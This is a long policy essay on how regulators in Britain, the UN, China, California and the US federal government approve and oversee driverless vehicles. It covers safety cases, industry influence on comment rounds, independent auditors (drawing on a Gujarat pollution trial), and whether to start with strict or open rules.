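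A reviewer who knew Texas law could find the missing road layout in an afternoon, but one who only checked that each claim had evidence attached would find nothing wrong. This kind of failure contributed to the deaths of all 14 people aboard an RAF Nimrod, a British surveillance aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006. BAE Systems had recently prepared a safety case for the Nimrod. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review, published in 2009, found that the company had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified". Many of the people involved had assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years.

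### Britain's careful and competent driver

Britain fixes a result, but describes it as a standard of driving instead of a number. The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* lets the transport secretary authorise a vehicle that can travel "safely and legally" with nobody monitoring it, in the places and conditions where it will drive. In judging safety, the secretary must consider a statement of safety principles, which must aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and British roads safer than they would otherwise be.

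The UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on the draft statement, explains that this is a higher bar than the average driver. It proposes ten principles, including obeying traffic law, anticipating hazards, responding safely to emergency services and staying within the operating domain.

The government decided against a numerical target, partly because for some years British trials will be too small to produce statistically significant results. Police crash records also vary in quality between areas, and crash counts come too late to help decide whether to authorise a vehicle. Officials plan to judge how the vehicles drive instead. The agency that runs Britain's driving tests has helped adapt its examiners' framework to driverless vehicles. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar approach for automated lane-keeping, modelled on a driver good enough to enter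 examiner training.

A vehicle that blocks a fire engine can fail the British test even if its fleet has an excellent injury record, so the test covers harms that crash rates miss. Its weakness is that the government infers that vehicles that behave like careful and competent drivers will be as safe as those drivers. An examiner sees only a sample of situations, and software can drive well in all of them but fail in another that any human would manage.

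Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence wanted a higher standard. Companies replied that nobody had defined one and that it would go beyond the emerging international rules, and the government largely agreed. The argument suits the companies, but they are right that a higher standard would be hard to apply until someone defines it.

The secretary's power is much stronger after authorisation. A single traffic infraction is enough for the secretary to vary, suspend or withdraw an authorisation without the company's consent, though the company can appeal. The secretary can also suspend an authorisation temporarily on suspicion alone during an inquiry. A fleet of thousands will probably commit some infraction every week, so the secretary could act against almost any large operator or against none, which leaves plenty of room for favouritism.

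The scheme is not yet running, and the government aims to have all of it in effect in the second half of 2027. The Act's authorisation provisions were not in force in June 2026, and the secretary can't authorise any vehicle until both Houses of Parliament have approved the statement. The consultation closed on September 9, according to *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026), a briefing by the law firm CMS.

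### The UN regulation

On June 24, 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body where governments agree on common vehicle rules, adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems. It voted separately under two treaties. Under the 1958 agreement, a vehicle approved in one member country can go on sale in the others without further checks. The United States, China and Canada belong only to the 1998 agreement, which has no mutual recognition of approvals, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). Officials expected the rules to enter into force in January 2027.

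The regulation is mostly a process rule. A maker must run a safety management system with internal and external audits. It must test in simulation, on tracks and on public roads. It must also write a safety case, equip its vehicles to record safety data and monitor them in service. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* describes the draft as having some requirements about results, such as that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", but no numerical thresholds. The general standard is a "competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026).

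Descriptions of the regulation differ. AAMVA (2026), the association of American state motor-vehicle administrators, supported the draft for its "performance-based" requirements. But according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a co-chair of the group that wrote it told the forum that the draft relied less on strict pass/fail tests than on the safety case, the management system and monitoring.

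In countries that approve vehicles before sale, an official would have to examine the school-bus argument, or its local equivalent, before the vehicle carried passengers. How well that works depends on the official. A maker can choose which national authority to ask, and an authority that charges for approvals has some reason to be lenient. At a drafting session in January, Switzerland asked whether the regulation's requirements for the competence of authorities would also apply to countries that receive approved vehicles. Britain's delegate answered that they would apply only to the country granting the approval. One weak authority could therefore admit a vehicle to dozens of countries.

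How strict the regulation is will also depend on guidance about what evidence to accept. The drafters planned to submit a revised version in September 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). A company that wants an easier test has more to gain from influencing that guidance than from reopening the regulation, and fewer people will be watching. The FIA, the international federation of motoring clubs, called the rules a beginning, not "the definitive validation of this technology", in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026).

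### China's mandatory standard

China voted for the UN rules and has written a more detailed national standard. It covers Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles and takes effect on July 1, 2027, according to China Daily's *Safety rules for self-driving cars unveiled* (2026). Its general test resembles Britain's, requiring the system to be as safe as a "qualified and attentive human driver" doing the same driving. China's delegate told the UN drafters that the national standard followed their text and added provisions to fit the Chinese regulatory system.

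Some of those provisions concern equipment. A Level 3 car must monitor whether its driver is able to take over, and it must show clearly whether automated driving is available, on or off. If the driver ignores a request to take over, the car must bring itself to the safest state it can. Inspectors can test these requirements, which should catch a car that hands control to someone who is asleep. They don't help with robotaxis, which have no driver to take over, so much depends there on how Chinese officials apply the general test.

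### The SELF DRIVE Act

The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 (H.R. 7390) would also rely on a safety case, but no official would have to read it before the vehicle went on the road. Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the January draft, under which NHTSA would issue a new standard by September 30, 2027. A maker would then complete a safety case for each version of its ADS, certify that it had done so, and give the safety case to NHTSA on request.

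The safety case would have to explain how the vehicle detects and responds to pedestrians, emergency vehicles and school buses. The bill introduced in February also lists compliance with local traffic laws, according to a House Committee on Energy and Commerce staff memo, *Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade Legislative Markup* (2026). The hypothetical company could therefore write its school-bus argument, certify it and begin service in Austin. NHTSA might ask for the safety case only after a school-bus camera filmed a violation.

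Michael Brooks, who runs the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, objected to this at a House hearing, comparing the safety case to a quiz that manufacturers "write themselves, grade themselves, and never have to turn in" (Brooks 2026). Supporters can answer that American carmakers already certify everything else themselves, and that lawyers for an injured person could use a careless safety case in court. But NHTSA can check a maker's brake certification by buying the car and measuring its stopping distance, and it has no such check on whether a vehicle responds "appropriately" to a school bus.

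That word also creates a legal problem. Federal law requires safety standards to be in "objective terms", and Sidley notes that the draft is full of words such as "sufficient", "appropriately" and "relevant". A company whose safety case NHTSA rejected could argue that the standard was too vague to enforce. The same requirement helps explain why Sidley expects the United States not to adopt the UN text. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), the agency should either start the process of adopting the text after the June vote or tell the forum in writing why it can't.

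The bill's override of state rules is more contentious. Existing law overrides a differing state standard only where a federal standard covers the same aspect of a vehicle's performance. No federal standard yet covers driving, so California can require permits. The bill would stop states from prohibiting the sale or introduction of a vehicle once its maker had developed a safety case that met the Act's requirements. A company's own document would then override the state's judgement of how the vehicle drives, even though no federal official had assessed its driving.

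Brooks fears that the clause would also weaken state traffic law, licensing, insurance rules and injury suits. Sidley reads the clause more narrowly because it refers to manufacturing, selling and introducing vehicles. On that reading, states might keep powers over vehicles already in use, such as revoking an operating licence. California's November 2026 freeway ban on Waymo might survive on Sidley's reading but probably wouldn't on Brooks's. Courts would have to settle the clause's reach case by case.

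Companies have a reasonable argument for a national rule. A truck going from Texas to California can't change its software at each state line, and start-ups have the most trouble dealing with many permit systems. Honda praised the bill for creating "a single national standard", according to Fox News. An industry group that represents Waymo pushed for it and unions opposed it, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026). A national permit with a proper review would meet the companies' argument equally well, but the draft would remove the states' review without creating a federal one.

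One improvement in the bill is that makers would have to report their systems' quarterly mileage for at least five years, which NHTSA doesn't require now. Brooks objects that the bill would collect less information about crashes than NHTSA's present order, and none about incidents short of a crash. He also criticises it for leaving out Level 2 cars, which have been involved in more deaths over the past decade than all the higher levels combined. A maker could avoid the bill's requirements by describing its system as Level 2.

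As of June 2026, the bill had made no progress since its 12–11 subcommittee vote on February 10, according to the legislative tracker FastDemocracy (*SELF DRIVE Act of 2026*, 2026). The full committee had not reached a bipartisan agreement on the bill, though its leaders still hoped to attach the bill to a large transport funding bill (Peters, Fischer and Little, *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*, 2026). The bill lapses if Congress doesn't pass it by January 3, 2027, when the current Congress ends.

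Another House committee agreed more easily on trucks, approving the funding bill itself, the BUILD America 250 Act, by 62 votes to 2 in May. The bill would require a truck maker's safety case to show that the vehicle performs at least as safely as a human-driven one. It would also require a human aboard any driverless commercial vehicle carrying hazardous materials or mainly children.

### Why most laws mix the three

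The truck bill combines a required result with a required process, and requires a human for the most dangerous cargo. The UN regulation combines a safety case with a data recorder and a ban on causing collisions. California's April 2026 regulations require both test miles and a safety case. Even the SELF DRIVE draft would require a way for passengers to stop the vehicle and get out.

Regulators can set a precise result only for something they can measure, so they rely on a process for the rest of driving. A process rule alone lets the company decide how safe its vehicles must be, which is why drafters add a general safety standard, such as that of a careful and competent driver. Mixed rules can also be a compromise between interests. An established company may prefer the process it already follows, while a newcomer may want a test it can pass without hiring a large safety department.

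The forms can also make up for each other's weaknesses. In the school-bus example, a track test with a bus on a five-lane road would have exposed the fault even if nobody had read the company's argument. But the official choosing the tests might not have thought of that road without a reviewer's list of the situations in the operating domain. Combining the forms means a newcomer has to pay for the test, the argument and the equipment. A regulator can reduce that cost by accepting a passed test as the evidence for a claim, so the company doesn't have to prove the same thing twice.

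## How can a regulator use the industry's experts without being led by them?

Someone has to judge the safety cases and test results that these rules require, and most people qualified to do so work for the companies. California and NHTSA both asked the industry to comment on detailed proposals in 2025. Enough of the replies are public to show which requests improved the rules and which only made them easier to comply with.

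### What California changed

The California DMV published draft regulations in April 2025 and took comments for 45 days. It revised the draft in December and again in January 2026, taking comments for 15 days each time. The first round brought 80 written comments, about a third of them from members of the public. The department classed 22 letters as general opposition and did not reply to their content, and it treated general support the same way. At its hearing in San Francisco, 28 of the 30 speakers represented companies or business groups. The other two represented a county transport agency and the city's taxi drivers.

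Waymo sent California's DMV marked-up text of the regulations. Its requests and the DMV's answers take up about 15 pages of the final statement of reasons, where the agency explains its rule. An agency can't easily ignore comments that detailed, and some companies' comments fixed plain errors. The draft's ban on hazardous cargo covered household cleaning products until Aurora and others proposed limiting it to loads that need a federal warning placard. Another clause would have required a manual override that police and firefighters could use. Zoox pointed out that state law requires access to an override only if the vehicle has one, and that the clause might ground its fleet, which has no manual controls. The DMV accepted the objection. As a result, firefighters can't move a Zoox themselves, but the original clause would have banned vehicles without manual controls to solve a towing problem.

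The best-known change replaced the count of disengagements with a count of system failures. Aurora, Kodiak, Nuro, Tesla, Volkswagen and others had objected to the draft, which would have required companies to report disengagements every month. The change improved the rule, because counting disengagements made a company with cautious test drivers look worse than one with careless ones. But the new count misses the times when a test driver stepped in because a working system had misjudged something.

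Companies can identify when a test driver's takeover prevented a collision. In 2020 Waymo published a study of its Arizona driving that simulated what would have happened if its test drivers had not taken over. It counted 29 simulated collisions alongside 18 real ones. California's DMV could have asked every applicant for the same figures, but it would have needed someone to check the simulations.

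The draft also required an individual permit for every remote assistant. Waymo wanted no such permits for assistants or remote drivers, and offered to keep records on them instead. The DMV kept the permit for remote drivers and dropped it for assistants. It reasoned that the permit lets it monitor a person's driving record, that assistants do not drive, and that they change jobs too often. This is fair, since a clean driving record is weak evidence that someone will give a stuck car good advice.

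The DMV also dropped a more useful requirement, which would have made applicants state how quickly they could retrieve a stopped vehicle, from where, and with how many people. Waymo had called these details changeable and competitively sensitive, and the DMV noted that it can still ask about particular incidents. A power cut in San Francisco left Waymo's vehicles blocking streets two days after the December comment round closed. The final rule still doesn't require these figures, so this change only loosened it.

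The DMV also scaled back the safety case. The April draft would have required a complete one, with data from road tests or simulation, although it described much of the contents as summaries. The final rule requires only a comprehensive description of a safety case and a description of the evidence. The DMV explained that companies keep revising a safety case for as long as the system exists, and that the full evidence may be "highly technical and voluminous". Waymo had argued, correctly, that a set of summaries isn't a safety case and shouldn't be called one, but the DMV kept the name. The invented school-bus argument failed because of the kinds of road the 300 trials had covered, a detail that a summary would probably leave out. A small department can't read everything, but it could have asked for the summary plus the full evidence behind a few claims it chose.

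The draft would also have required companies to send a revised safety case within ten business days of any material change. Companies complained that "material" was unclear. Zoox asked the DMV to apply the deadline to only part of the file, and the DMV dropped the requirement. Yet in the same document, the DMV told Volkswagen that a change to a first-responder plan is material if it affects how police and firefighters deal with the vehicle. A similar definition would have worked here. The DMV's copy of the description can now go out of date between applications unless the DMV asks for an update.

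As with the updates, the DMV gave up more than Zoox had requested on the deadlines for answering its questions about incidents. The draft gave companies 72 hours to answer a preliminary notice and ten days to answer a fuller request. Zoox asked for seven and 21 business days. Volkswagen suggested requiring immediate fixes within 72 hours and allowing longer to find the cause, which was a better rule than the draft. The DMV removed the default deadlines and required a "good faith effort" within a reasonable time, which it can shorten in an emergency.

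One change strengthened the DMV's position by confirming that it may consult outside technical experts when it reviews a safety case, a practice state law already encouraged. In response to worries about trade secrets, the DMV pointed out that contracts oblige the experts to keep them. It didn't mention conflicts of interest in its explanation, though few people both know this technology well and have never worked for a developer. The rule also makes consultation optional, so a busy official can skip it.

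### What California refused

The DMV turned down requests from the largest operator, from truck developers, and from a trucking company that wanted stricter rules.

| Request | Who made it | The DMV's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Let experienced companies report crash rates against a human benchmark instead of disengagements and hard braking | Waymo | This would favour large fleets, because small ones can't produce statistically significant results, and it would be too slow for close oversight. |
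| Report braking only above 8 metres per second squared | Waymo | This would leave out many relevant conflicts on the road. |
| Stop treating an open recall as grounds for suspending a permit | Waymo | The department must be able to act when a defect is an imminent hazard. |
| Drop the fixed test mileage | Tesla, Kodiak and others | The department needs enough road data to compare with the safety case. |
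| Require more than 500,000 test miles for trucks | Knight-Swift, a trucking company | The figure is sufficient, judging by testing in other states. |
| Let heavy trucks use any road with a limit of 25 miles an hour or less | Aurora, Gatik and others | Homes and schools are too close, so trucks may use such roads only on a direct route to places like depots. |
| Hold a public hearing after more than three accidents | Members of the public | A fixed count is too rigid, and the department can restrict a permit at any time. |

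The best reasoning in the document is its answer to Waymo's first request. Waymo has the strongest crash statistics in the industry, and a rule built around them would have turned its lead into a regulatory advantage. Waymo also said that raising the braking threshold to eight metres per second squared would cut reports by more than 98% without reducing their value. But that is close to the hardest braking most cars can manage, so a car could brake sharply for no reason and never appear in the data.

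A regulator can refuse a company's request and still rely on the industry for its numbers. The DMV based its mileage thresholds for cars on test data from manufacturers that already had driverless permits. The thresholds therefore reflect how many miles successful applicants drove in testing, which has no particular connection to how many miles it takes to expose a fault.

The DMV tended to hold firm where it could check a request against a statute, a measurement or the position of smaller competitors. It gave way more easily when a company said a requirement was burdensome. Waymo estimated that the draft would cost it tens of millions of dollars over two years, and Zoox estimated the cost to the industry at more than $50 million. Those totals don't show what any single requirement would cost. Recording how many retrieval staff a company has is surely cheap, but a new system for reporting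 braking may not be.

### Why NHTSA gave up on independent assessors

Unlike California's rule, NHTSA's *ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* (2025), or AV STEP, would have required each participating company to submit an assessment of its safety case by an independent body with specialist knowledge. The assessor would also have checked whether the company followed industry standards. NHTSA would have set conditions for each participant and published much of what it received.

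Admission to the program would not have meant that a vehicle was safe. NHTSA acknowledged that existing test methods couldn't determine whether it was, and that the data and metrics for a proper standard did not yet exist. It wanted the program partly to collect them.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2025), whose members make most of the vehicles sold in the United States, sent a long and mixed reply to NHTSA's proposal. Some of its points would have improved the proposal. NHTSA had wanted reports of sudden jerks, but the carmakers explained that a jerk without strong braking or acceleration usually means an uncomfortable ride, not a near miss. They also warned that a bare count of hard stops can't show whether the car reacted correctly to somebody else's mistake.

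Other requests from the carmakers would have severely weakened the program. They wanted companies to report only traffic offences that police had ticketed. California has the most rides, but its police issue notices of noncompliance instead of tickets, so companies might have had no offences to report there. The carmakers also doubted that independent bodies could assess an ADS, and asked NHTSA to let manufacturers certify their own safety cases. Their doubt is reasonable, because few outsiders have ever done this work, but that is also a reason to train independent assessors.

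Safety groups took the opposite position. According to Crowell & Moring, the National Safety Council called for a mandatory program because it believed unproven technology doesn't belong on roads with unpredictable conditions. Commenters also disagreed about whether a federal program should displace state rules, as the carmakers had requested as a reward for taking part.

NHTSA attributed the June 2026 withdrawal to a fresh review of the proposal, the comments, and progress on its other initiatives. Crowell & Moring's reasons include the expected lack of participants and objections to independent assessors, whom the agency had considered essential. Because the program was voluntary, companies only had to make clear that they would stay out, whether or not they won the argument about assessors. Waymo already needed no federal permission, so joining would have brought it paperwork and publicity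 for little benefit.

NHTSA also said that faster exemptions were achieving the same goals. They give companies that need exemptions much of what AV STEP offered, without the outside assessor. NHTSA could have made independent assessment a condition of every exemption, and those companies would have had to accept it. That still would not have covered Waymo, and making the whole program compulsory would probably have required a new federal standard or law.

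### Giving outsiders a seat

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite argued that regulators and companies often achieve more by cooperating than by fighting in court, but that working closely together also makes capture easier. They proposed adding a public-interest group as a third party. The group would see all the information the agency sees, take part in negotiations between the agency and the company, and have the same right as the agency to sue the company. A company would then have to win over the group as well as the agency, and rival groups could compete to replace one that had grown too friendly with the company.

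Such a group might well have noticed when California dropped the figures on retrieving stopped vehicles. San Francisco's transport, police and fire departments sent the DMV a joint letter in the first round. These departments know things the companies don't, such as how long a fire engine waited behind a stalled car. City officials want a say in federal rules too. *A national AV framework must address the needs of cities* (2026) describes recommendations that NACTO, the national association of city transport officials, sent to NHTSA. But cities have their own interests, and many run buses that compete with robotaxis for passengers.

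Access to information is the easiest part of the proposal to arrange, because the confidentiality contracts that bind the DMV's experts could bind a group's experts too. Funding is harder, since few charities can afford someone able to judge a safety case. California's Public Utilities Commission already offers a partial answer by making utilities pay the costs of groups that contribute substantially to its decisions. The scheme covers electricity, gas, water and telephone cases but not robotaxis, even though the commission regulates their fares. Extending it to robotaxis would require a change in the law.

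A right to sue carries the most risk, because a taxi association or a union could use it to hold up a competitor for years in the public's name. It would be safer to let the group demand a written decision within a fixed time and sue only when the agency ignores its own rule. Insurers are good candidates for a seat because they pay for crashes whoever causes them, and their research institute has already checked Waymo's record independently.

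### Publishing reasons and balancing panels

California's statement of reasons is a safeguard because without it, nobody outside the DMV could tell that Zoox asked for a longer deadline and didn't get one. But the DMV answered several companies' complaints about mileage with nearly the same paragraph, which makes it hard to tell whether anyone weighed their different arguments. The record of comments also starts with the published draft, though industry may have been talking to officials long before that, as Wagner found with air pollution rules. An agency could fix this by publishing a log of its earlier meetings and the documents companies handed over.

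For each concession, the regulator could also state what information it will lose and where else it can get it. The DMV partly did this when it relied on its power to ask about incidents. If it had done this for retrieval staff, it would have seen that asking after an incident can't show whether a company has enough people before the DMV approves a bigger fleet.

Talking to experts in person is useful, but outsiders can't follow it as easily as written comments. In November 2025, NHTSA held a workshop on automated driving where participants discussed technical topics at round tables and gave the agency feedback. An engineer may admit something in conversation that a company's lawyers would delete from a letter. But safety groups that weren't there need to know what was said in order to respond, so the agency should publish a summary, leaving out names if people won't speak frankly otherwise.

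A regulator can also consult a formal panel. US law already requires federal advisory committees to be fairly balanced in their points of view. Balance helps most on questions of value, such as how long a driverless vehicle may block a lane before the operator must send someone. It helps less on technical questions, because if eight of a panel's ten members can't read the braking data, they will probably defer to the two who can, and those two are likely to work for developers. A panel therefore needs technical staff who report to it.

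### Engineers on the public payroll

A regulator can have fewer engineers than Waymo, but it needs enough to decide which claims to check and to repeat the calculations. For example, Waymo claimed it could discard 98% of braking reports without losing anything of value. An engineer with a month of the raw data could pull out the events Waymo would discard, watch a random hundred of them, and count how many were near misses or stops for no reason. The DMV rejected the claim on judgement, probably correctly, but this test would have settled the question and perhaps produced a better threshold than either side proposed.

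Ten engineers at $250,000 each, including overheads, would cost $2.5 million a year. At Waymo's recent pace of about 1.5 million California rides a month, a fee of 14 cents a ride would pay for them. But a per-ride fee would tie the department's budget to the industry's growth, which could make officials reluctant to restrict a fleet. The legislature could avoid this by fixing the total in advance and dividing it among permit holders.

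Agencies will find it harder to recruit experts than to pay them. The best candidates will come from developers and may want to go back, so a long ban on returning would leave posts empty. A shorter ban, perhaps a year, combined with a rule that nobody reviews a former employer, seems a sensible compromise. Agencies could also borrow engineers from universities and national laboratories. Some work has to stay in-house, because someone at the agency must know enough to judge whether an outside expert has done a good job.

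### What a trial in Gujarat showed about auditors

The strongest evidence about assessors comes from pollution control in India. The state of Gujarat required many industrial plants to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and colleagues tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help.

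The two-year experiment covered 473 plants, about half of which were randomly assigned to the new system. These plants no longer chose their auditors. Instead, auditors were assigned to them at random and paid a flat fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' readings. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in chimney smoke, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, as you would expect if they had invented numbers so that plants would pass. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report a plant as complying when it wasn't. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement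 didn't come just from hiring better people.

The plants also cut their emissions by a modest 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the drop at the plants that had polluted most. Because the researchers changed several things together, the trial can't show whether random assignment, central payment or the repeat measurements had the largest effect. Gujarat's regulator added random assignment of auditors to its rules in 2015.

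AV STEP might have reproduced the old Gujarat system. The assessment was to be part of the company's own application, so the company would presumably have found and paid the assessor. An assessor who hopes to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. If the regulator chose the assessor and paid from a common fund, much of that pressure would disappear. This part of the Gujarat result should apply to any industry.

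Repeat measurements work less well for driverless vehicles. Two engineers measuring the same chimney should get roughly the same number, but two honest assessors can disagree about whether a safety case is convincing. Still, much of what driverless companies report can be counted, including miles, hard braking, blocked lanes and track trials. Suppose a company omits 5% of its reportable braking events. If the regulator picks 60 such events at random from the vehicles' raw logs and looks for each one in the company's reports, it has a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. This works only if the company keeps the logs and doesn't know in advance which ones the regulator will request.

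To check assessors' judgements, the regulator could give them a safety case with a known gap, like the missing road layout in the school-bus example, and see who finds it. It could also have two assessors review the same real case separately, then publish where they differ. Both methods cost more than a single review, but there are only a handful of developers to assess.

Assigning assessors at random does little to make them independent if only three firms are qualified and all of them also sell consulting to developers. The regulator would have to bar assessors from selling other services to companies they might assess, which could shrink the pool further until universities or foreign testing bodies joined it. Even an honest report won't change a company's behavior unless the company expects the regulator to act on it.

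### Standards that the industry writes

Some of a rule's content comes from standards that others wrote, so it never goes through a comment round. The DMV took its list of what a safety case should contain from the best practices of the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, which SAE International and three carmakers launched in 2019. After comments from companies including Waymo and Kodiak, the department also replaced its own definition of a remote assistant with SAE's. That definition firmly distinguishes advising a vehicle from driving it, and the DMV relied on the same distinction when it dropped the assistants' permits.

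Borrowing a committee's standards has advantages. A company that operates in ten states would rather learn one vocabulary than ten, and a small agency could not write standards this detailed. Federal law generally tells agencies to use standards from consensus bodies where practical. The main danger is what a committee leaves out, because an outsider reading the finished standard can't see which proposals failed or who opposed them.

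Standards bodies have some protection against being dominated by companies. Many are accredited by the American National Standards Institute, whose rules are generally meant to keep any single interest to no more than a third of the group voting on a safety standard. A consortium of companies doesn't have to follow that rule. UL 4600, first published in 2020 as a standard for the safety cases of driverless vehicles, came from a panel that included insurers, academics and government officials as well as developers. A regulator choosing between two standards should ask who voted on them as well as what they contain.

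A regulator that adopts an industry standard should specify the edition. Waymo and Volkswagen wanted California's crash-reporting rule to follow future versions of NHTSA's order automatically. The DMV instead tied its rule to the June 2025 version and will keep applying it even if NHTSA rescinds the order, so a federal change can't weaken California's rule without a new round of comments. The same approach would stop a standards committee from changing a state's regulations by publishing a new edition.

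NHTSA faces these questions in ASCEND, its own consortium with SAE. The agency is planning driving standards and has begun to upgrade safety guidance from 2017. If it works out a draft with industry engineers first, the draft will be hard to change by the time the public can comment. The remedies for standards committees would also suit ASCEND. NHTSA could reserve seats for insurers, fire departments and disability groups and pay their costs, limit developers to at most a third of the votes, and publish drafts together with any dissent.

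NHTSA could also divide the work according to what each side knows. Developers know best how their vehicles fail, what a test track can reproduce and which measurements are reliable. Deciding what failure rate is acceptable is a policy question, and developers have the most to gain from a lenient answer, so NHTSA's own staff should set the pass marks and explain them publicly. The agency has fewer people to do this after its job losses in 2025, and leaving the pass marks to the consortium would be easier.

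## Should rules start strict and loosen as evidence accumulates?

Regulators have to set the first pass marks for driverless vehicles before most fleets have driven far enough to show what those marks should be. They can start with strict limits and relax them as results arrive, or admit vehicles freely and tighten the rules when something goes wrong. Either plan works only if regulators change the rules when the evidence changes, and they have often been years late in both loosening and tightening them.

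### Why start strict

Regulators know least about a new ADS when it first carries passengers. Capping the fleet limits how many people are exposed to the risk while regulators learn more. Many of those people are pedestrians and cyclists who, unlike patients in a drug trial, never agreed to take part.

David Collingridge, who studied technology policy, gave another reason in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", he wrote, and by the time the need is obvious, change has become slow and expensive. One of his cases was leaded petrol, which American companies began selling in 1923. Carmakers then designed engines that relied on it. The US government started phasing it out in the 1970s and banned it for road cars only in 1996.

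Driverless taxis aren't entrenched yet. If Waymo's vehicles left the road tomorrow, most of their passengers could call a human driver instead. In ten years a city might have cut its night buses because robotaxis cover the same streets, and many taxi drivers will have found other work. An official deciding whether to suspend the fleet then would have to consider stranded passengers as well as crashes.

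A strict start also gives companies a reason to pay for tests, since the evidence might win them a wider permit. Once a company has that permit, the same tests can only cost it money or get it into trouble.

Collingridge advised choosing options that are easy to correct later, rather than simply being strict, because nobody can reliably predict a technology's harms. This supports capping the fleet only if the cap itself is easy to remove.

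### What a strict start can cost

Limits on a fleet can keep it from driving enough to justify lifting them. A fleet needs about 275 million miles without a death to show that it is probably no deadlier than human drivers. Under a cap of 10 million miles a year, that would take more than 27 years. Some problems also appear only in large fleets. Fifty cars would probably also have stopped when San Francisco's traffic signals went dark, but they wouldn't have blocked enough streets to keep dispatchers on the phone.

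A cap that treats every company alike can still favour the rich ones, because a small fleet is unlikely to earn back its fixed costs. Alphabet and Amazon can absorb the loss for as long as the cap lasts, while a start-up has to find investors who believe officials will lift the cap.

Restrictions can also remain after the reasons for them have gone, and New York's taxi cap is an uncomfortable precedent for anyone planning to cap robotaxis. The city limited the number of taxi licences in 1937, when the Depression had filled the streets with empty cabs. The number settled at 11,787 after the Second World War and stayed there until 1996. Owners could sell their licences, which fetched more than $1 million each by 2014, and many had borrowed against them. Every new licence threatened the value of the old ones, so the cap became entrenched in the way Collingridge expected technologies to.

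### An invented system over two years

Suppose human drivers have one serious crash per million miles. A company offers an ADS that has a 70% chance of halving that rate and a 30% chance of doubling it, and the regulator learns which after the first year. The system drives a billion miles a year with an open start and 10 million with a capped start.

Human drivers would have 1,000 serious crashes over a billion miles. A good system would avoid 500, while a bad one would add 1,000. The open start avoids an average of 0.7 × 500 − 0.3 × 1,000 = 50 crashes in its first year. If the regulator then withdraws a bad system at once, the open start avoids another 0.7 × 500 = 350 in the second year. The capped start avoids less than one crash in its first year, then 350 in the second if the regulator promptly lifts the cap on a good system. The table gives the expected number of crashes avoided over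 both years.

| | Regulator acts promptly | Regulator acts a year late |
|---|---|---|
| Open start | 400 | 100 |
| Capped start | 350 | 1 |

In the bottom right cell, the cap stays in force through the second year whether the system is good or bad.

Each extra year that a bad system stays on the road adds 300 crashes on average, and each extra year that the cap stays adds 350. The open start also avoids 50 crashes in the first year. If the cap would be lifted on time, the open start is better only if the regulator can withdraw a bad system within about two months. If lifting the cap would take a year, the open start is better as long as withdrawal takes less than 16 months. So the choice depends largely on whether permissions or restrictions are harder to undo.

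The choice also depends on how likely the system is to be good. The open start's first year does more good than harm on average only if that chance is above two-thirds. At 60%, the first year would add an average of 100 crashes, and the capped start would be better even if the regulator withdrew bad systems on time. The averages also hide how bad the worst case is. The open start carries a 30% chance of 1,000 extra serious crashes in a year, compared with 10 extra crashes under the capped start, and a legislature might be reluctant to accept another applicant after the larger number.

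The cap also has to be large enough for the regulator to tell a good system from a bad one. Over 10 million miles, a good system would have about five serious crashes and a bad one about 20. A regulator that lifted the cap after ten crashes or fewer would misjudge either kind only about 1% of the time. Over one million miles, a good system would average 0.5 serious crashes and a bad one 2. A bad system would then have about a one in seven chance of no serious crashes in its first year, and a good one would have about a four in ten chance of at least one. The regulator would need several more years to tell them apart, and during that time the cap would probably be holding back a good system.

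The open start produces evidence sooner, because a fleet that size would drive 10 million miles in under four days. If the regulator could spot a bad system and stop it within a month, the open start would avoid about 675 crashes over the two years. But real fleets can't start that big. Waymo drives about 300 million miles a year after more than 15 years of development, so even a company with no cap grows in steps, at a pace it chooses. A regulator could also get much of the open start's speed by ending the cap after 10 million miles instead of after a year.

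### Supersonic flight

An aircraft flying faster than sound makes shock waves that people on the ground hear as a boom. In the 1960s the US government flew military jets over several cities to find out how residents would react. According to NASA (2023), the tests over St. Louis and Oklahoma City left little doubt that the public would not accept routine booms. A ban on civil supersonic flight over land took effect on April 27, 1973.

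FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), which proposes repealing the ban on supersonic flight over land, recounts the clear reasoning behind it. In 1973 nobody could monitor or control booms well, and researchers couldn't identify an acceptable level. The FAA explained that it had no objection to speed itself, and that aircraft might one day fly supersonically without a boom reaching the ground. It left a good route for new evidence by keeping a procedure for authorising individual test flights, partly so that a future aircraft could prove it could do this.

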